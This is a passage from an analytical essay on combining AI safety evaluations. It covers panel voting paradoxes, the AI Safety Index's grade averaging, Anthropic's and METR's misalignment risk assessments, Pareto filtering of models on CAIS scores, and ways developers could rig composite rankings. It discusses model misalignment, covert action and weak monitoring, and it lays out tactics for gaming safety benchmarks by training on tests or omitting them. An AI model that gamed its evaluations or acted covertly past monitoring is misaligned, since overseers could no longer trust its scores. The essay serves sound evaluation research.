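The criteria vote blocks far fewer safe models because Ana's mistake on one criterion and Ben's mistake on another don't combine to block a model. If safe and dangerous models are equally common, the conclusion vote is better only when wrongly approving a model is more than about 13 times as bad as wrongly blocking one.

These figures assume that the evaluators are equally good at judging every criterion. If Ana is a virologist, Ben a security engineer and Cara an expert on deception, each of them has failed the model on the subject they know best, and two non-specialists have outvoted them each time. The unanimous verdict of "unsafe" then seems much more credible than the three majorities. The majorities would be more credible if each evaluator had instead failed the model on the subject they knew least about.

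Voting on the criteria also gives evaluators a reason to misstate their opinions. Ana thinks the model is unsafe because of virology. She could also vote to fail it on Agent Red Teaming, even though she thinks it passes, which would make that vote 2–1 against and block the model. If the evaluators voted on the conclusion instead, she could vote no without misstating her opinion.

For severe harms, it seems best to hold both votes and delay release when the results conflict. The panel can then find out whether its members disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept. More testing might settle a disagreement about the facts, but it won't settle one about acceptable risk.

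### How the AI Safety Index combines its reviewers

The July 2026 AI Safety Index used seven reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. As the Future of Life Institute describes the procedure, reviewers read the evidence on the indicators and gave each company one letter grade per domain, with no fixed weights on the indicators. They graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The Institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. If $g_{rd}$ is reviewer $r$'s grade for a company in domain $d$, and $n_d$ reviewers graded that domain, the company's score is

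$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r} g_{rd}$$

If all seven reviewers graded every domain, the overall score would be the same whether we first averaged each reviewer's six grades or each domain's seven grades. The discursive dilemma could not arise, because the panel's score would always be the average of its members' own scores. This is no longer guaranteed if reviewers skip domains, or if a company has to reach a minimum grade in every domain, as in the example with Ana, Ben and Cara.

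Reviewers do not give companies an overall grade under this procedure. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate", and the company received a D+ in that domain, but its average was a C+. A reviewer who thinks a company should fail outright for having an inadequate plan to control superhuman AI could not express this through the average.

#### Gaps between grades

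Averaging letter grades assumes that the gaps between them have fixed sizes. Moving from D to C adds 1.0, the same as moving from B to A, although improving poor precautions to mediocre ones may reduce risk by much more or much less than improving good ones. Adjacent grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except that F is 0.7 below D-. This larger gap matters because a third of the 54 published domain grades are Fs.

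The conversion back to letters has large effects too. All nine overall grades fit a rule of rounding down:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
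| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding to the nearest grade would have failed only Mistral and given the best company a B-. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though one passage in the Institute's report gives it a C+. Even if all seven reviewers graded all six domains, raising about three of OpenAI's 42 grades by one step would have earned it a C+.

Rounding also hides why one company ranks above another. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, but Z.ai ranks higher because of decimals that the letters leave out.

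#### Influence of reviewers and domains

When grades are averaged, reviewers who spread theirs widely have more influence. Suppose five reviewers give company X a B- and company Y a C+, while two others give X a D and Y a B. Y has the higher average, 2.50 to 2.21, even though five of the seven reviewers prefer X. A median would favour X, but that isn't clearly better, since the two dissenters may have noticed something serious. The Institute gives reviewers absolute standards for each grade, which should reduce differences in spread that come only from grading habits. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how large those differences are.

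A reviewer's influence also depends on how many others graded the same domain. One grade counts for 1/42 of a company's score if seven people graded the domain, but 1/18 if only three did. A harsh reviewer in one domain lowers most companies' scores together, which affects their grades more than their ranking.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the score, even though governance has only four indicators and information sharing has ten. The four safety composites, including HELM Safety and the CAIS average, are among the nine indicators in the domain on current harms. A reviewer who weighted those nine equally would give the four composites together about 7% of the overall score. The Index therefore mostly measures what companies do and disclose, and gives little weight to how their models behave in tests.

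Anthropic's first place does not depend much on weighting the domains equally. It leads in every domain except risk assessment, where it and OpenAI both have a C+. OpenAI could overtake it only if risk assessment had more than half the total weight, assuming the other five domains shared the rest equally.

#### Objections to the grades

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts. It makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and it argued that businesses can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk.

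The objection has some merit. One indicator covers protections against removing a model's safeguards by further training, and these are much harder to provide once the weights are public. Testing Mistral's model alone also leaves out any controls that a customer adds, though an attacker who downloads the model won't add them. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework or governance structure. Z.ai also releases open-weight models, and it got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

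Axios points out that several panellists share strong concerns about advanced AI. Averaging seven reviewers reduces the effect of one person's quirks, but not of a view that most of them hold. A panel with different views might give higher grades for existential safety on the same evidence. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent, and says that poor transparency can be hard to distinguish from poor practice.

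### The same conclusion for different reasons

Evaluators can also agree on a verdict while disagreeing about why it is true. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger of misalignment, in which a model has goals or tendencies its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

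Anthropic supported the rating with several separate claims, including that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

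"Anthropic and METR agree that the risk is low" would be true, but it would hide how long the agreement is likely to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable enough to cause one, and to get past the safeguards. Two evaluators estimate the chance of each step, given the ones before it:

| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Gets past safeguards | Overall risk |
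|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts alignment and safeguards | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Trusts limited capabilities | 50% | 4% | 50% | 1% |

Both evaluators put the risk at 1%. If the next model is more capable and both put the middle figure at 80%, their estimates become 1.6% and 20%. A developer who had recorded only the 1% would have no warning that one of its evaluators was about to object strongly.

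Three evaluators can all call the risk low even though a majority of them rejects each reason for thinking so. This happens when each evaluator trusts a different one of the three barriers and thinks the other two are weak, and it is the reverse of the discursive dilemma.

A short verdict can keep some of the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, used the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". That is fair, but it omits the dependence on limited capabilities and how much checking lay behind the agreement. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

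METR has also reached split verdicts on the risk that AI will automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's original evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

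METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible but call for different actions. Someone who heard only that the risk was low might see no need for new precautions.

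Readers can't always examine the reasons behind a verdict. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a plausible safety concern. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. When the evidence has to stay secret, evaluators can at least publish which claims they accept and reject, and what change in a model would make them withdraw their agreement.

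## Pareto filtering and portfolios

People who can't agree on how to weight the metrics can still narrow the models to a short list. Pareto filtering does this by removing every model for which another model is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. A portfolio is a small set of models that includes a best or nearly best model for every weighting in some class.

### Dominance in the CAIS table

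One model dominates another if it is at least as safe on every metric and safer on at least one. When scores measure harm, model $i$ dominates model $l$ if

$$s_{ij} \le s_{lj} \ \text{ for every metric } j, \quad \text{and } s_{ij} < s_{lj} \ \text{ for at least one}$$

No set of positive weights can put the dominated model ahead, so people with very different priorities can agree to drop it.

On the CAIS table, GPT-5.5 dominates DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its narrowest margin is 1.8 points, on TextQuests. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both dominate Mistral Large. No model dominates any of the other five, so Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok, GLM 5.1 and Gemini pass the filter.

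The filter needs no common scale, and bad or missing data often doesn't change its result. Qwen3.6 Max would remain whatever its missing Agent Red Teaming score was, because only Grok beats it on TextQuests and Qwen beats Grok on MASK. On HELM Safety, Qwen dominates Grok, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral, which cuts eight models to four. Gemini's doubtful zero for social bias makes no difference, because Opus would still dominate Gemini if that score were anything up to 0.99.

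The drawback of Pareto filtering is that one excellent score protects a model from elimination. GLM survives the filter on HELM Safety because it has the only perfect score for social bias, even though its 0.46 on XSTest is by far the worst in the table.

### Why the filter weakens as metrics are added

Each extra metric gives every model another chance to beat its rivals at something. Suppose the metrics are independent of each other and no two models tie. Let $E(n, d)$ be the expected number of survivors among $n$ models on $d$ metrics. With one metric only the best model survives, so $E(n, 1) = 1$. With more,

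$$E(n, d) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{E(k, d-1)}{k}$$

To see why, we can rank the models on the last metric, safest first. Only the models ahead of the $k$th model can dominate it, so it survives if it would survive among the first $k$ models on the other $d-1$ metrics. On average, $E(k, d-1)$ of those $k$ models would survive, and each is equally likely to do so, so the $k$th model's chance is $E(k, d-1)/k$. Adding up these chances over all the models gives the formula, which also follows from a theorem in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009).

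| Independent metrics | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors out of seven models | 1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives the number of independent metrics at which the Pareto filter stops removing models. For a large number of models $n$, this threshold is about $2.885 \ln n$, or about 13 metrics for 100 models. *aiXamine* has 121 models and 46 tests, which is far above the threshold, so if its tests were independent, the filter would almost certainly remove no models.

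Real metrics usually agree more than this. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) applied a slightly stricter definition of dominance to votes from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous AI replies. Only 3 of 35 models were undominated on five objectives, compared with about 21 if the objectives had been independent. A model that people prefer for code is probably also good at mathematics, so a few strong models can dominate most of the others.

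Safety metrics may not have such a common factor. The Future of Life Institute values the CAIS tests partly because their scores correlate little with general capability. Pareto filtering leaves five of the seven entries in the table, which is fewer than the 6.5 expected from independent tests but still most of them.

### Survivors that are never best

Gemini and GLM survive the filter, but no weighted sum ranks either of them first. Let $a$, $v$, $h$, $k$, $m$ and $t$ again be the weights on Agent Red Teaming, virology, HLE miscalibration, MASK, Machiavelli and TextQuests. Gemini beats Grok only if

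$$22.1a > 55.6v + 7.8h + 5.5k + 2.0m + 14.9t$$

and it beats Opus only if

$$0.3m + 2.0t > 23.5a + 57.2v + 22.2h + 36.7k$$

Gemini can't beat both Grok and Opus with the same weights. Gemini beats Grok only if the weight on Agent Red Teaming is large enough for $22.1a$ to exceed $2.0m + 14.9t$. But then $23.5a$ also exceeds $0.3m + 2.0t$, so Gemini loses to Opus.

GLM has the same problem with a different pair of rivals, Opus and GPT-5.5, because no weights put it ahead of both. It beats Opus only on MASK, by 1.3 points, and loses to it by 1.2 on TextQuests, so it comes out ahead only if $1.3k > 1.2t$, which means $t$ must be less than about $1.08k$. It beats GPT-5.5 only on TextQuests, by 2.4 points, and loses to it by 5.9 on MASK, so it comes out ahead only if $2.4t > 5.9k$, which means $t$ must be more than about $2.46k$.

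Averaging two models' scores shows the same thing more simply. The average of Opus's and Grok's scores is lower than Gemini's score on all six tests. On any weighted sum of the tests, this average falls halfway between Opus's and Grok's totals, so at least one of them must beat Gemini. The same argument applies to GLM, using a weighted average of three-quarters Opus and one-quarter GPT-5.5.

That leaves Opus, GPT-5.5 and Grok. Each is best under some weights, since Opus has the lowest score on virology, GPT-5.5 on MASK and Grok on TextQuests. Together they form an exact portfolio for all weighted sums, because whatever weights an evaluator picks, one of the three has the lowest total.

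An evaluator could still reasonably choose Gemini. Ceilings of 70 on Agent Red Teaming and 20 on TextQuests would pass Gemini and fail every other model in the table. Any model that survives the filter can be the only one to pass some set of ceilings, because an evaluator could set them at that model's own scores. An evaluator who might use thresholds therefore needs to keep all five survivors, while one committed to weighted sums needs only three.

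### Approximate portfolios

A portfolio can be smaller if nearly best is good enough. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025), in *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, give a general definition. Take a class of objectives, such as all weighted sums, where lower values are better. A set of options is an $\alpha$-approximate portfolio if, for every objective $h$ in the class, it contains some option $x$ with

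$$h(x) \le \alpha \min_{y} h(y)$$

where $y$ ranges over all the available options. An exact portfolio has $\alpha = 1$.

On the CAIS table, Grok is the best one-model portfolio for all weighted sums, with $\alpha = 4.88$. Its worst case is an evaluator who cares only about MASK, where Grok scores 48.3 and GPT-5.5 scores 9.9. Opus alone has $\alpha = 5.33$, and its worst case is TextQuests, where Grok scores 3.9.

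GPT-5.5 and Grok are the pair with the best guarantee, $\alpha = 1.57$. They have opposite strengths, so one of them is always tolerable. But the pair omits Opus, which wins at least 85% of random weightings. If virology and MASK each get half the weight, GPT-5.5 and Grok score about 47 and 46, while Opus scores 29.7. The guarantee has to cover every weighting, so weightings that almost nobody holds strongly influence which pair is best. Opus and Grok would suit most evaluators better, although their guarantee is slightly worse, at 1.73.

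The factor also depends on where zero is. Changing a metric's unit has no effect, because the class already includes every possible weight. Subtracting each score from 100, so that higher is safer, changes the factor a lot. Opus alone then achieves at least 82% of the best available score under every weighting, although its harm score could be more than five times the best model's. The harm scores seem more relevant when they are rates of serious misbehaviour, since five times as many incidents probably do about five times the damage.

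### How the algorithms work

Finding these portfolios is easy with seven models but much harder for a planner with millions of possible places to put pharmacies. Gupta and colleagues set out to solve this harder problem.

For weighted sums, their algorithm lays a grid over the possible weights and finds the best solution at each grid point. A small change in the weights changes every total only slightly, so each solution is nearly best for the weights around it. The drawback is the number of grid points. With $N$ objectives, the guaranteed size for $\alpha = 1 + \varepsilon$ is

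$$N\left(\frac{12 \ln(4Nu/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{N-1}$$

where $u$ is the largest ratio between two objectives for the same solution. For the CAIS table $u$ is about 23, from Grok's 90.1 and 3.9. Even for $\alpha = 2$, the bound is then more than 10 billion, which is useless for choosing among seven models. Gupta and colleagues prove that exponential growth in the number of objectives is unavoidable without further assumptions.

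Much smaller portfolios are enough for families with a single parameter that runs from the sum of the scores to the worst score. The p-means are one example, since dropping the division by $n$ turns the plain average into a sum without changing how any p-mean ranks the options. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the best solution for the plain sum.
2. Raise $p$ until the best achievable value has fallen by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$, and add the best solution at that point.
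3. Repeat until $p$ reaches the worst-case rule.

Without the division by $n$, a solution's value never rises as $p$ increases. Between two steps, the earlier solution's value is therefore no higher than it was at the start, and the best achievable value has fallen by less than a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$, so the earlier solution is still good enough. A sum of $N$ scores is at most $N$ times the worst of them, so the process takes about $\log_{1+\varepsilon} N$ steps. Six metrics need at most four solutions for $\alpha = 2$ and about 20 for $\alpha = 1.1$.

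Gupta and colleagues tried this on a plan to add 10 pharmacies to 206 existing ones in Mississippi. They divided residents into 16 groups by congressional district, poverty and whether they lived in a town. Their text mentions three solutions, but their table lists four. Every solution reduced the number of "medical deserts", poor areas far from a pharmacy, from 348 to about 300, but different solutions benefited different people. For poor rural residents of one district, the average distance to a pharmacy fell by 14% under the solution that minimised the sum and by less than 1% under the one that minimised the worst group's distance.

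*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy for choosing actions that earn rewards. Several groups of people have different rewards, and higher is better, so $p$ runs from minus infinity (the worst-off group) to 1 (the average). Here $\alpha$ is below 1, and 0.9 means achieving at least 90% of the best possible result.

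The algorithm starts at $p_0 = -\ln N / \ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about −17 for six groups and $\alpha = 0.9$. The p-mean there is so close to the worst group's reward that the best policy at $p_0$ also meets the guarantee for every lower $p$. The algorithm then searches for a higher $p$ up to which that policy is sure to meet the guarantee, adds the best policy at the new $p$ to the portfolio, and repeats until $p$ reaches 1. The portfolio's size is at most proportional to $\ln \kappa / \ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest.

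The portfolios were small in all three of the settings that Kim and colleagues tested:

| Setting | Policies in portfolio | Share of the best result achieved, at the worst $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated disaster aid | 1 | 71% |
| | 2 | 90% |
| | 4 | 99.8% |
| Health calls to mothers in India | 1 | 92% |
| | 2 | 98% |
| Simulated taxi service | 3 | 97% |
| | 8 | 87% |
| | 10 | 99% |

Four randomly chosen policies reached only 61% in the disaster setting. The taxi portfolio of eight policies fell short of its 90% target, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in the training. They also propose a method that uses less computation because it trains or evaluates the best policy for fewer values of $p$. In the disaster setting, this method reached 92% after two values and had not improved after five, while the full algorithm needed 62 to reach 100%.

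Both teams designed their methods for choosing facilities or policies, and neither tested them on AI safety scores. The definition of a portfolio carries over directly, as does the idea of checking a small set against a whole family of rules. In their experiments on health calls and disaster aid, Kim and colleagues chose from finite sets of pre-trained policies, much as a buyer chooses from finished models. The bounds on portfolio size matter less to a buyer, who has few models to choose from, but could matter more to a developer who can train many versions of one model.

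The p-mean results also assume that the objectives share a scale, which is true of distances to a pharmacy but not of deception in games and willingness to answer virology questions. A portfolio also covers only its own family of rules, so one built for p-means doesn't settle disagreement about weights. On the CAIS table, Opus by itself is an exact portfolio for the p-means from the average to the worst score, yet it can be more than five times worse than the best model on a weighted sum.

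It can still settle arguments about $p$. GLM and Gemini swap order twice as $p$ rises, but GLM's p-mean is never more than 1% above Gemini's, so the right value of $p$ is hardly worth debating.

### Dominance when scores are uncertain

Dominance depends on which model scores better on each metric, however small the difference. Opus doesn't dominate GLM only because GLM leads by 1.3 points on MASK, and DeepSeek would have passed the Pareto filter if it had scored two points better on TextQuests.

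Noise usually makes a Pareto filter keep too many models. Suppose a model is truly slightly worse than its rival on all six metrics, and each measured difference has an independent 10% chance of pointing the wrong way. The comparison fails to remove the model if even one does, which happens 47% of the time. The filter is less likely to mistakenly remove a model with one real advantage, because that happens only if the measured difference on that particular metric is wrong.

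An evaluator could let a model dominate another despite being up to three points worse on some metrics. Opus then dominates GLM, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the survivors are the same three models as in the exact portfolio. Three points may be too much to ignore on Machiavelli, where most scores are close together.

More testing is a better answer where it is feasible. Shan and colleagues propose a method that estimates how often each model wins on each objective, settles the clearest cases, and then collects more comparisons only for the rest. Under their assumptions, it finds the correct set of survivors with at least 95% probability. On recorded Arena votes, a version that kept testing every model needed 4 to 17 times as many comparisons. Close cases still require a lot of testing, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the comparisons needed. Shan and colleagues also left out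 ties, which would be common in safety tests because two cautious models will often both refuse.

Another problem is that a Pareto filter compares averages, and some judgements have no meaningful average. Suppose graders rate each reply as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful:

| Model | Harmless | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 95% | 0% | 5% |

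A is safer than B no matter how much worse severe harm is than mild harm, but A is safer than C only if a severely harmful reply is more than twice as bad as a mildly harmful one.

Generalised stochastic dominance (GSD) extends this reasoning to several metrics at once, some with meaningful distances and some with only an order. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It considers every way of scoring outcomes that never prefers an outcome that is worse on all the metrics, and that respects the sizes of differences where those sizes are meaningful. One option dominates another if its expected score is at least as high under every such way of scoring. The options that no other option strictly dominates form the "GSD-front", and finding it doesn't require choosing weights.

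Garces Arias and colleagues used the method to compare text written by people with text an AI model generated in five ways. They combined an automatic quality score with two sets of human ratings. Their test assumes that an option is not on the front unless the evidence rules out domination by each rival. They can also check how many unrepresentative prompts would overturn the result. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) had earlier used this kind of dominance to rank eight machine learning methods on three criteria.

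That burden of proof would suit a developer's claim that its model is among the safest, but it suits a regulator's short list less well, because a small test might not provide enough data to put a good model on the list.

### Choosing fewer metrics

Since each added metric weakens the filter, an evaluator might prefer a smaller set of metrics. *Metritocracy* offers a definition of a representative subset. Let $C(N, r, a)$ be the number of metrics in the full set $N$ that rank model $a$ in the top $r$ places. A subset $K$ has positional representation for group size $g$ if, for every model and every $r$,

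$$C(K, r, a) \ge \left\lfloor \frac{C(N, r, a)}{g} \right\rfloor$$

With $g = 3$, for example, a model that comes first on three metrics must come first on at least one metric in the subset. A simple algorithm finds such a subset by listing all these requirements and repeatedly picking the metric that satisfies the most remaining ones. For each of BIG-Bench, HELM and a set of hospital quality measures, it found a smaller subset than the one in use, with a stronger guarantee.

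The CAIS table shows that the definition can allow more than one set of tests, and that the choice between them can change the short list. For $g = 3$, two tests are enough, and Agent Red Teaming and Machiavelli qualify. GPT-5.5 has the best score on both, so it dominates every other model and is the only one on the short list. But virology and Machiavelli also qualify, and with those two tests Opus, GPT-5.5 and Grok all survive. The first pair gives a single winner only because it omits virology, on which GPT-5.5 does much worse than Opus.

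*Metritocracy* also has a version that protects chosen groups of metrics, such as all the tests in one language. This version still does not guarantee that any single test is protected, but evaluators can start the algorithm with tests they have already chosen and let it add others. Another property, positional proportionality, ensures that the share of metrics ranking a model in the top $r$ differs from its original value by at most $\varepsilon$. Borda scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, then also change by at most $\varepsilon$. For seven models and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee requires up to about 260 metrics, so it is meant for very large collections.

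The paper warns that a biased full set will produce a biased subset, and that a subset chosen for today's models may not suit later ones. With only six tests, there is little reason to drop any.

### The decision that remains

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody still has to make the final decision. Kim and colleagues complain that a Pareto filter leaves people to choose "without clear guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs". A regulator has to either allow or block a release, and can't do that by listing three models.

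For that decision, the objection seems right, because surviving the filter doesn't make a model safe. If GLM and Gemini were the only two models available, both would survive, and both answer nearly all of the dangerous virology questions. Absolute thresholds suit this decision better than the filter does. They also suit it better than a rule requiring each new model to be at least as safe on every test as one already approved. If Mistral, the worst model by average, had been approved, Opus would fail that rule because it scores 20.8 on TextQuests to Mistral's 19.5.

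The objection is weaker when the task is to choose among models, because the short list shows which value judgements still matter. A committee using a weighted sum doesn't need to argue about GLM or Gemini. Choosing GPT-5.5 over Opus means giving virology less than 15% of the weight. Choosing Grok over Opus means giving TextQuests more than about 52% of the weight, if the other five tests share the rest equally. If the committee agrees that every test deserves at least 10%, Opus is best however they divide the remaining 40%.

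Those conditions should appear next to the names. Without them, a list of Opus, GPT-5.5 and Grok looks like a three-way tie, and a buyer could think it's fine to pick the cheapest.

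## How a developer can look safer without being safer

Every rule so far takes the table of scores as given. But developers supply much of the information in these tables, and a good verdict can win them customers or let them release a model sooner, so some may be tempted to improve the verdict without making their models safer.

Gaming an aggregation rule means improving a model's verdict more than its behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous virology questions. The model has become safer if it also refuses new ones written by another team, but if it refuses only the questions in the test, only its score has improved. Many cases fall in between, because training on a test's questions may also teach a model to handle similar ones.

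A developer may omit a test from its report for honest or strategic reasons, and the gap in the table looks the same either way. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500. The best models do so well on these older tests that the scores barely separate them, which is a good reason to drop the tests regardless of how a particular model scored.

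The calculations below use the CAIS table to show what is possible. They are not evidence that any of these companies did it.

### Training on the tests as a form of bribery

In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. This holds for any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings of three or more candidates, as long as any candidate could win and no one voter always decides the result. Under Borda count, for example, someone who wants GPT-5.5 to beat Opus 4.7 could rank Opus last, below models they think are worse.

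The theorem doesn't apply directly to metrics, because they have no preferences to misreport. MASK's ranking, for example, follows from what the models said under pressure. Misreporting is a concern for a panel of people who rank models, since they may have favourites. With metrics, the danger is that a developer changes how a test ranks its model, which is more like bribing a voter than voting dishonestly.

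In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues make this comparison exact by treating each test as a voter and training a model on the test's questions as a bribe to that voter. The bribe moves the developer's model up that test's ranking without changing the order of the other models, which election theorists call shift bribery. Training on a given test costs the developer the same whether its model moves up one place or all the way to first.

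Finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is provably NP-hard under Borda count and mean win rate. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every possible table of scores, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software found exact answers for a benchmark with 57 tests, and with six tests a developer could check all the combinations by hand.

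A more useful number is the smallest set of tests that a developer would have to train on to put its model first. Under the mean, this is easy to work out. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the model's average and the leader's, and let $G_{(1)} \ge G_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the most the model could gain on each of the $n$ tests, from largest to smallest. The answer is

$$k = \min\left\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge n\Delta\right\}$$

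Multiplying the gap by $n$ gives the total points the developer needs to gain. The developer then trains on the test with the most room for improvement, then the next, until the gains reach that total. On the CAIS table a perfect score is zero, so a model can improve on a test by at most its current score.

| Model | Total points behind Opus 4.7 | Largest possible gains | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
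| GPT-5.5 | 44.9 | 84.0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.6 | 90.1 | 1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 118.3 | 98.4 + 75.8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 137.3 | 99.5 + 68.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 152.6 | 100 + 90.9 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 206.8 | 100 + 90.9 + 80.5 | 3 |

When scores are averaged, even the lowest-ranked model could come first by mastering half the tests. A model has the most room to improve on the tests it does worst on, so a developer can raise the average most by faking those results. Under Borda count, Mistral would need to master four tests to come first.

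Gordienko and colleagues calculated the same number for every model on two large benchmarks: HELM's version of MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks. The medians are:

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% of tests | 54% |
| Median | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Mean win rate is hardest to rig because a huge lead on a test counts no more than a tiny one. Suppose the leader beats 97% of the other models on a typical test, and an ordinary model beats 50%. If training on a test raises the ordinary model's win rate on it to 100%, the model must train on 94% of the tests to catch up. If the verdict uses mean scores instead, and the leader averages 75% and the ordinary model 50%, the ordinary model can catch up with perfect scores on half the tests.

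However, few developers would try to push a mediocre model into first place, and the rules differ less for models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five or fewer tests could put about 1.0% of models first under the mean, 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. So for models near the top, pairwise majority may be at least as hard to rig as mean win rate.

The calculation also favors the developer by assuming that training on a test produces a perfect score, that the model gets no worse at anything else, and that rival models stay the same. Gordienko and colleagues note that leaked questions may help only partly and can harm performance on other tasks.

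Both benchmarks measure ability rather than safety. Safety composites usually have far fewer tests, and teaching a model to refuse a known list of prompts is probably easier than teaching it to solve hard reasoning problems. The percentages may therefore be too optimistic when applied to safety, though a model that learned to refuse too broadly would lose points on a test such as XSTest.

### Leaving tests out

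A developer can look safer without any extra training by choosing which results to publish. Without the virology and miscalibration tests, GPT-5.5 averages 32.0 and Opus 4.7 averages 34.6, which reverses their order. Removing only the virology test leaves Opus ahead by 0.6.

Grok 4.3 can also come first. Without Agent Red Teaming and MASK, it averages 36.0, which puts it ahead of Opus at 36.8. Of the 63 ways to choose one or more of the six tests, Opus comes first in 41, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Grok in 9. The other four models never come first, whichever tests are chosen and however they are weighted.

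A worst-case rule is easier to game by omission. Dropping virology alone cuts GPT-5.5's worst score from 84.0 to 52.0, below Opus's 56.0, which reverses their order.

These omissions would be easy to defend. A company that sells office software could call virology irrelevant to its customers, and many people consider overconfidence a matter of quality rather than safety. One way to check such a defence is to see whether the company uses the same selection of metrics for its next model, when the results may be less convenient.

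### Adding near-duplicates

A developer that helps to design a composite could also add tests that resemble the ones its model does well on. If the CAIS average, where lower is safer, had five more tests with the same scores as TextQuests, Grok would come first with 27.4 to Opus's 28.4. Reaching a fixed pass mark can take fewer added tests. One extra copy of MASK would lower GLM 5.1's average from 54.5 to 49.0, which is enough to pass if the limit is 50.

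Near-duplicate models can also change a verdict. Under Borda count, GPT-5.5 beats Opus 14 to 16 (the lower rank sum wins). Suppose Anthropic released a second model that was very slightly worse than Opus on every test. It would rank just behind Opus each time, pushing GPT-5.5 down a place on the three tests where Opus is ahead. GPT-5.5's rank sum would rise to 17, and Opus would win with 16. A company that sells several versions of one model could cause this without meaning to.

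The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a requirement to prevent this in 1987. He defined clones as a group of candidates that every voter ranks with no outsider in between. A rule is clone-proof if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the group wins or, if it loses, which outsider wins. Borda count fails, as the example shows. Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, is clone-proof apart from some ties. It accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle. Averages and worst-case rules are also clone-proof because they score each model separately.

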